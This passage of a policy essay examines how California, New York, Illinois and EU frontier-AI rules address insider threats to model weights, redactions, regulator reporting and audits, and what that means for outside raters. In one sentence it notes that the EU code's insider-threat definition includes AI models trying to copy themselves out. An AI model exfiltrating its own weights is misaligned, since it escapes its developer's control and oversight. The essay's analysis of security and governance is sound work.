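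| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, on a model similar to California's | 1 January 2027 | A framework and reports on models |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Large developers, with audits for those above $500 million in revenue | Audits from 1 January 2028 | A framework, reports on models and audit results |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it, for their most capable models | Published on 10 July 2025 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to manage risk |

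The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish how they approach ten topics. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists the topics, two of which concern a company's own staff. One is securing unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The other is catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models.

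A large developer that publishes nothing on either topic is breaking the law, so a rater can treat complete silence as a failure without guessing what happens inside the company.

But the law doesn't say which controls a company must have. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans. A company could describe its approach to insiders in general terms without mentioning two-person approval, and a rater still wouldn't know whether it had that control.

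The law's rules on redactions are more helpful. A company may remove details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, among other reasons. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full text for five years. Raters can therefore put an explained redaction in its own category, between disclosure and silence.

Suppose the invented company marks four of its seven unmentioned controls as redacted. A rater could treat those four as unknown and the other three as absent, and score the company between 2/10 and 6/10. That seems fairer than a flat 2/10, although a company could leave a control out of its framework instead of redacting it.

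The law also makes empty text riskier by prohibiting large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But developers must also follow their own frameworks, so each precise promise adds some legal risk, which gives them a reason to write vaguely.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so a company could tell the state a lot about these risks while raters see nothing.

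Raters also wouldn't necessarily hear about a theft. Under the law's reporting rules, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If an employee copied the weights and sold them, the company wouldn't have to report it under that part of the definition unless someone was hurt as a result.

New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as largely tracking those in California and New York, with published frameworks and reports on models. The Illinois framework must cover cybersecurity and risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

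Illinois, like California, requires large developers to report to the state on internal use. They must send summaries to the state's emergency management agency every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily exceed the $500 million revenue threshold, but the laws apply to them only if they also train large enough models. xAI says it complies with California's law. It is unclear whether DeepSeek or Zhipu meets both conditions, so their lack of a framework doesn't show that either has broken a law.

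### The European code and insider threats

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) reported that those rules were in force by September 2025. Companies can use the Code of Practice to show they comply, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code.

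The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers the most capable models. The AI Act presumes a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting had assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Signatories must set a security goal that covers insider threats. The chapter's definition of these includes senior managers, disgruntled employees, spies who get jobs at the company, accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy themselves out.

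The code then lists measures, which is more than any of the American laws do. Signatories must:

- run background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access;
- train staff to recognise and report insider threats;
- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights;
- approve each person's access to the weights explicitly, and check these approvals at least every six months;
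- limit how many people have less restricted access to the weights;
- check training data for signs of tampering;
- test the integrity of their staff periodically.

A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. The list leaves out two-person approval and logs of what employees ask a model to do, so it covers theft and sabotage better than it covers employees who misuse an internal model without copying it.

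Raters should interpret silence differently when a company has signed the code. A signatory that says nothing about background checks has already promised to run them or find an alternative, so a rater who scores its silence as absence is assuming that it broke its promise. That may be true, but it is a stronger claim than saying that the company has disclosed nothing. And because the code is public, a signatory that confirms it runs these checks tells attackers very little they couldn't already assume.

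The code also lets companies tell the regulator much more than the public. For each model, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report describing their security goal, all their security measures and how these meet the goal. They can't redact the report unless national security law requires it. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can remove anything from the summary that would weaken their security.

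A European regulator could therefore know exactly how a company controls staff access while a rater gives it a zero for publishing nothing. The AI Office should also hear about thefts sooner than California would. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights, within five days, even if no one was hurt.

The security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. When DeepSeek or Zhipu releases a stronger open model, some of their competitors' closed models could become exempt. A company with an exempt model may have nothing to report about its security, and a rater can't always tell whether the exemption is the reason for a company's silence.

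### Would confidential audits answer the secrecy objection?

An auditor could check the invented company for all ten controls and publish only the total, six. Its score would be 6/10 instead of somewhere between 2/10 and 9/10, and attackers wouldn't learn which four are missing. The company could no longer claim that security prevents it from being rated.

This works only if the auditor is competent and independent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes how Illinois tries to ensure both. Auditors must have shown competence in the safety of the most capable models. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result.

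Illinois also requires developers to give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, as Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, explains. An auditor could see, for example, an access rule that the company had removed from its public framework. Developers can require auditors to follow security and confidentiality rules.

Few laws require audits yet. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires them. An earlier draft of California's bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have introduced them in 2030, but the final law left them out. The European code calls for regular outside security reviews only if a company's own expertise is inadequate.

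The Illinois audits may also reveal less about insider controls than the law's wording suggests. The auditor's report must assess the developer's "internal controls", a phrase that DLA Piper (2026) quotes from the law. But Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these as controls for complying with the law, such as designating who is responsible for ensuring that the company follows its framework. These differ from limits on which employees can copy the weights.

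An auditor would check those limits if the company had promised them in its framework. If the company had promised only "appropriate measures" against insiders, the auditor would have little to test, and the company could pass even if dozens of engineers could copy the weights without anyone else's approval.
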